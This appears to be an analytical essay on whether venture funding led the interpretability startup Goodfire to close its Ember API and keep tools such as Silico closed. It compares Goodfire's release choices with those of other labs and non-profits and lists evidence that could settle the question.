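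After the Series B, Goodfire closed the API and added no SAEs to its download page, but it published papers faster than before. It then made Silico more widely available than it had been in February. By August 2026, individual researchers could download Silico for macOS, according to the research firm Verdantix, and companies could install an enterprise version on their own machines. The download may not be free or open source.

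The timeline also includes no releases from before Goodfire had venture investors. The company was founded in June 2024 and announced its seed round that August. The dates can therefore help test whether bigger rounds made Goodfire more closed, but not whether taking venture money at all did.

### Was February 2026 a coincidence?

Suppose Goodfire was always going to close the API at some point between January 2025 and August 2026, and the month was random. Two of those 20 months had a funding round:

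2 ÷ 20 = 10%

A closure one month before or after a round would probably have looked just as suspicious. With those months included, six of the 20 months (30%) would have raised suspicion, so a coincidence is quite possible.

The month probably wasn't random, though. Companies often save product and website changes for a big announcement, such as a funding round, so the two events could fall in the same month even if no investor had an opinion about the API.

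It is also unclear whether the deprecation notice went up before or after that month's funding news, because the notice survives only in a cached copy. In Latent Space's podcast episode about the Series B, *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a co-host still described Goodfire as a company that ships an API.

Statements about how Goodfire would spend the money are weak evidence about investor pressure. Work-Bench, one of the investors, listed research and the next version of the product as uses, but its wording closely follows the company's press release, which Venture Capital Access Online's *AI Lab Goodfire Raises $150M at $1.25B Valuation to Design Models* (2026) reproduces. Work-Bench was evidently repeating Goodfire's plans, so its statement isn't independent evidence of what investors wanted.

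### Other reasons to close the API

Hosting costs are a weak explanation for Ember's closure. Two rented GPUs, the minimum for the 70B model, would cost about $44,000 a year, or 0.03% of the Series B, and ten times as many would still cost 0.3%. A company short of cash might close a service to save that much, but more likely before a funding round than just after one. Staff time is a more plausible reason. Goodfire had a little over 40 employees, according to Latent Space, so one engineer maintaining Ember would have been more than 2% of its staff.

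Goodfire may have closed the service because demand was low, but the only usage figure shows rapid growth. Contrary Research reported in August 2025 that usage was nearly tripling each month. At that rate, it would have grown several hundredfold by February 2026. Goodfire would have had little reason to close a business that had grown that much, so either growth slowed sharply or the service started out tiny. The Llama SAEs had few downloads, which fits low demand, but many people who wanted an API would never have downloaded the files.

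A move away from SAEs explains more than investor pressure does. Ember was built around SAEs, but by the time of the Series B, Goodfire's staff were telling Latent Space that SAE features sometimes did worse than classifiers trained on raw activations at tasks such as detecting hallucinations, harmful intent and personal information. Businesses pay for those tasks. Goodfire had uploaded its last SAE six months before the round. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes researchers across the field going "back to the drawing board", including many who had no investors.

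But in the same podcast episode, Goodfire's staff still used SAEs to find the slang feature they turned up and down in Kimi K2. The change of method is a good reason to stop maintaining an old Llama service, but it doesn't explain why Goodfire didn't replace that service with a public API for newer models or methods.

A change in Goodfire's customers fits the most evidence. In its Series B announcement, Goodfire said it engages "deeply and selectively" with teams building high-stakes or frontier systems, and was taking on "a few select design partners". It had already built Rakuten's privacy filter, and the host of Latent Space recalled hearing about its production customers in December 2025. In May 2026 Goodfire announced that it had passed a SOC 2 Type II audit, a security check that large companies often ask their suppliers to pass. These audits usually cover at least three months of operation,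 so Goodfire was probably preparing for large customers by the time of the Series B.

The platform may also not have been ready for the public. *This startup's new mechanistic interpretability tool lets you debug LLMs*, an article about Silico, quotes Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, as saying that a gap had to be filled before customers could use the platform by themselves. If so, it made sense for Goodfire to develop it with a few partners first. The wider launch that summer fits this explanation.

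These explanations don't rule out investor influence, because investors may have prompted Goodfire to seek different customers. An investor could ask for a credible plan to reach hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue without mentioning openness. Goodfire's managers might then conclude that a cheap API wasn't worth an engineer's time. They could also have reached that conclusion without such a request, and the public record would look the same in both cases.

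### The offer from OpenAI

Goodfire's dealings with OpenAI in 2026 are another test because investors' money was at stake. OpenAI's leaders, including Sam Altman, spoke to Goodfire several times that summer while trying to understand security breaches caused by OpenAI's own models, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'*. The Chinese technology site IT之家 relays more of that report in *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*. A senior OpenAI manager proposed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, or some other commercial arrangement. The companies didn't agree on a sale, and Goodfire's managers thought that staying independent and selling to several AI developers could be worth more in the long run.

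At $5 billion, a Series B investor would have made four times its money in well under a year. A Series A investor would have made about 22 times, after allowing for the 12% of the company that the Series B investors bought:

($5 billion ÷ $200 million) × 0.88 = 22

If any investors pressed for a quick sale, they did not get one, but some may have preferred to hold out for more. Nobody has reported what Goodfire's investors said about the offer. The managers' reported reason was commercial, and concerned whom Goodfire would sell to rather than what it would publish.

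Cammarata's essay is harder to reconcile with pressure to keep valuable research secret. Altman was particularly interested in his work during the talks, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, yet Goodfire let him publish his main findings. It may have kept the audit software and neuron labels private, which would be more useful to a competitor than the essay, but a company whose investors wanted strict secrecy would probably have delayed publication.

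The same reporting suggests that Anthropic is unlikely to control Goodfire directly. IT之家 reports that Anthropic invested $1 million in 2025, which bought 0.5% of Goodfire at a $200 million valuation. Shareholders of a private Delaware public benefit corporation need at least 2% to sue over its purpose. Anthropic's stake is also too small for its votes to influence Goodfire, though it could still do so through personal ties or future business.

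### What laboratories and non-profits have released

Google DeepMind funds its interpretability research from the revenue of its parent company, Alphabet. It released more than 400 SAEs for the Gemma 2 models as Gemma Scope, then released Gemma Scope 2 for Gemma 3 in December 2025. It had already published the models' weights, so the SAEs revealed little that outsiders couldn't have studied themselves. It doesn't appear to have released any SAEs for Gemini, its closed commercial model.

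Anthropic has venture investors, but they are backing Claude rather than sales of interpretability tools. In May 2024 it described three dictionaries of features (sparse autoencoders) for Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features. It let readers browse some of the features but did not release the dictionaries' weights. A year later it released an open-source library for circuit tracing, which maps how features in one layer contribute to features in later layers and to the output. The library works on open models such as Gemma 2 2B. Anthropic apparently still hasn't published a full dictionary for any version of Claude.

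EleutherAI is a non-profit research group funded by grants and donations. It has published SAEs for Llama models, along with code for training SAEs and labelling their features. What it has added in 2026 is unclear. Neuronpedia, which also depends on grants and donations, published its website's code in 2025. It is a useful comparison with Ember because it also costs money to run. Months after Ember closed, Neuronpedia still offered Goodfire's Llama SAE for free.

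Transluce is a non-profit laboratory that builds tools for understanding AI systems. It has published descriptions of the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, along with the code used to generate them. In November 2026 it became one of four outside groups that OpenAI chose to assess its models. The others are Goodfire, Apollo Research and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

This is a rare chance to compare Goodfire with other organisations at the same laboratory. The assessors can receive internal material such as model checkpoints, source code and training data, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports, though each gets only what its task requires. Their publication terms differ, according to TheZvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

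- Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.
- Transluce has six weeks, and can't share results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will work on monitoring and debugging training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and it will publish some of what it learns as the work goes on.

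TheZvi thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work. That seems right, since a service mainly for the client's own engineers is more like Goodfire's other engagements than like an independent audit. But Transluce, which has no venture investors, accepted strict limits too. OpenAI can restrict what any outsider publishes because it owns the models.

A venture-funded firm can also publish work on training data when the model's owner wants openness. Ai2 (2026), a non-profit that releases its Olmo models with their training data and code, described how Goodfire used those materials to trace unwanted behaviour to preference training, in which a model learns from examples of better and worse answers. Goodfire could hardly have published the same details about a bank's model.

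### Which factor fits the cases best?

The next table applies three rules to 12 cases. Under the first, an organisation keeps its work closed if its investors need interpretability to make money. Under the second, it keeps its work closed if the model's weights are private. Under the third, it keeps what it sells closed and releases the rest.

| Case | Outcome | Investors need interpretability to pay? | Model's weights public? | Item part of a paid product? |
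|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, SAEs for Gemma | Open | No | Yes | No |
| Google DeepMind, SAEs for Gemini | None found | No | No | No |
| Anthropic, dictionaries for Claude | Selection to browse | No | No | No |
| Anthropic, circuit-tracing library | Open | No | Yes | No |
| EleutherAI, SAEs and code | Open | No | Yes | No |
| Neuronpedia, website code | Open | No | Yes | No |
| Transluce, neuron descriptions for Llama | Open | No | Yes | No |
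| Transluce, results on OpenAI's internal models | Restricted | No | No | Unclear |
| Goodfire, SAEs for Llama | Open | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Goodfire, SAEs for DeepSeek R1 | Open | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tilde, SAEs for Llama | Open | Yes | Yes | Apparently not |
| Goodfire, Silico | Sold | Yes | Often | Yes |

The investor rule fits six of the 12 cases, no better than chance. It fails for Gemini, Claude and Transluce's work at OpenAI, where organisations without such investors kept things closed or had to keep them closed. It also fails for all three sets of SAEs from startups. The rule about the model's weights fits 11 cases and fails only for Silico, which Goodfire keeps closed although it works on open models. The product rule fits eight cases and fails for three, and it can't be applied to Transluce's work at OpenAI unless we know whether OpenAI pays for that work.

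These counts are a rough guide, because the cases aren't a random sample and choosing different ones would change the score. Including more of Goodfire's restricted software, for example, would raise the scores of the investor and product rules. The second rule's success is also less impressive than it looks, because a laboratory gives up little by withholding an SAE for a model that outsiders can't run. Guide Labs doesn't fit that rule neatly, since it trained Steerling itself and decided both how to interpret it and whether to publish the weights.

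Whether a dictionary gets released depends mostly on whether the model's weights are public. For software, it seems to matter more whether the owner sells it. Anthropic, EleutherAI and Neuronpedia give their software away. Goodfire gives away SPD, which it doesn't sell, but hasn't released Silico or its system for very large models openly.

In these cases, only firms with venture money sell interpretability software. Founders take venture money largely because they plan to sell something, so the two factors occur together. Goodfire might keep Silico closed because its investors expect a return, or because any company that depends on software sales would do the same. To separate these explanations, we would need to compare it with a firm that sells interpretability tools and has no venture investors.

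### What evidence would help?

Goodfire's board papers from April 2025 to February 2026 would be the most useful evidence. If staff proposed closing Ember before talks about the Series B began, the round probably wasn't the cause, though earlier investors might still have been. Budgets could reveal more than minutes, because a revenue target that Ember could never meet would have ended the API even if the directors never discussed closing it.

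Former employees could say who first suggested the closure and what alternatives the company considered. One person's account might be misleading, because an engineer might hear only that "the strategy has changed" and a director might never hear about the maintenance work. Accounts from several people in different jobs would be much more convincing, provided Goodfire released those people from any agreements not to criticise it.

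Monthly figures for Ember's paying customers, token use and engineering hours would test the more ordinary explanations for its closure. If use fell through late 2025, low demand would probably be enough to explain it. If use kept rising and the service took little work to maintain, a deliberate move to different customers would be more likely, but the figures would not show who wanted that move.

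A release policy written before a funding round would make later changes easier to judge. Goodfire could promise to publish an SAE's weights and labels within six months of retiring the product that used them. Dropping that promise soon after a round would be much stronger evidence of investor pressure than the dates available now. The closest example so far is Goodfire's December 2024 promise to release Ember's SAEs, which it kept before the Series A. It doesn't seem to have made a similar promise about its newer tools.

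The work at OpenAI may produce better evidence sooner. Transluce hopes to begin a second assessment in early 2027, with broader access, and Goodfire has said it will publish as it goes. If Goodfire reports much less than Transluce about the same kind of finding, OpenAI's ownership of the models can't by itself explain the difference. The contracts would then matter, because OpenAI may have set different limits for each group, or Goodfire may have published less than it was allowed to.
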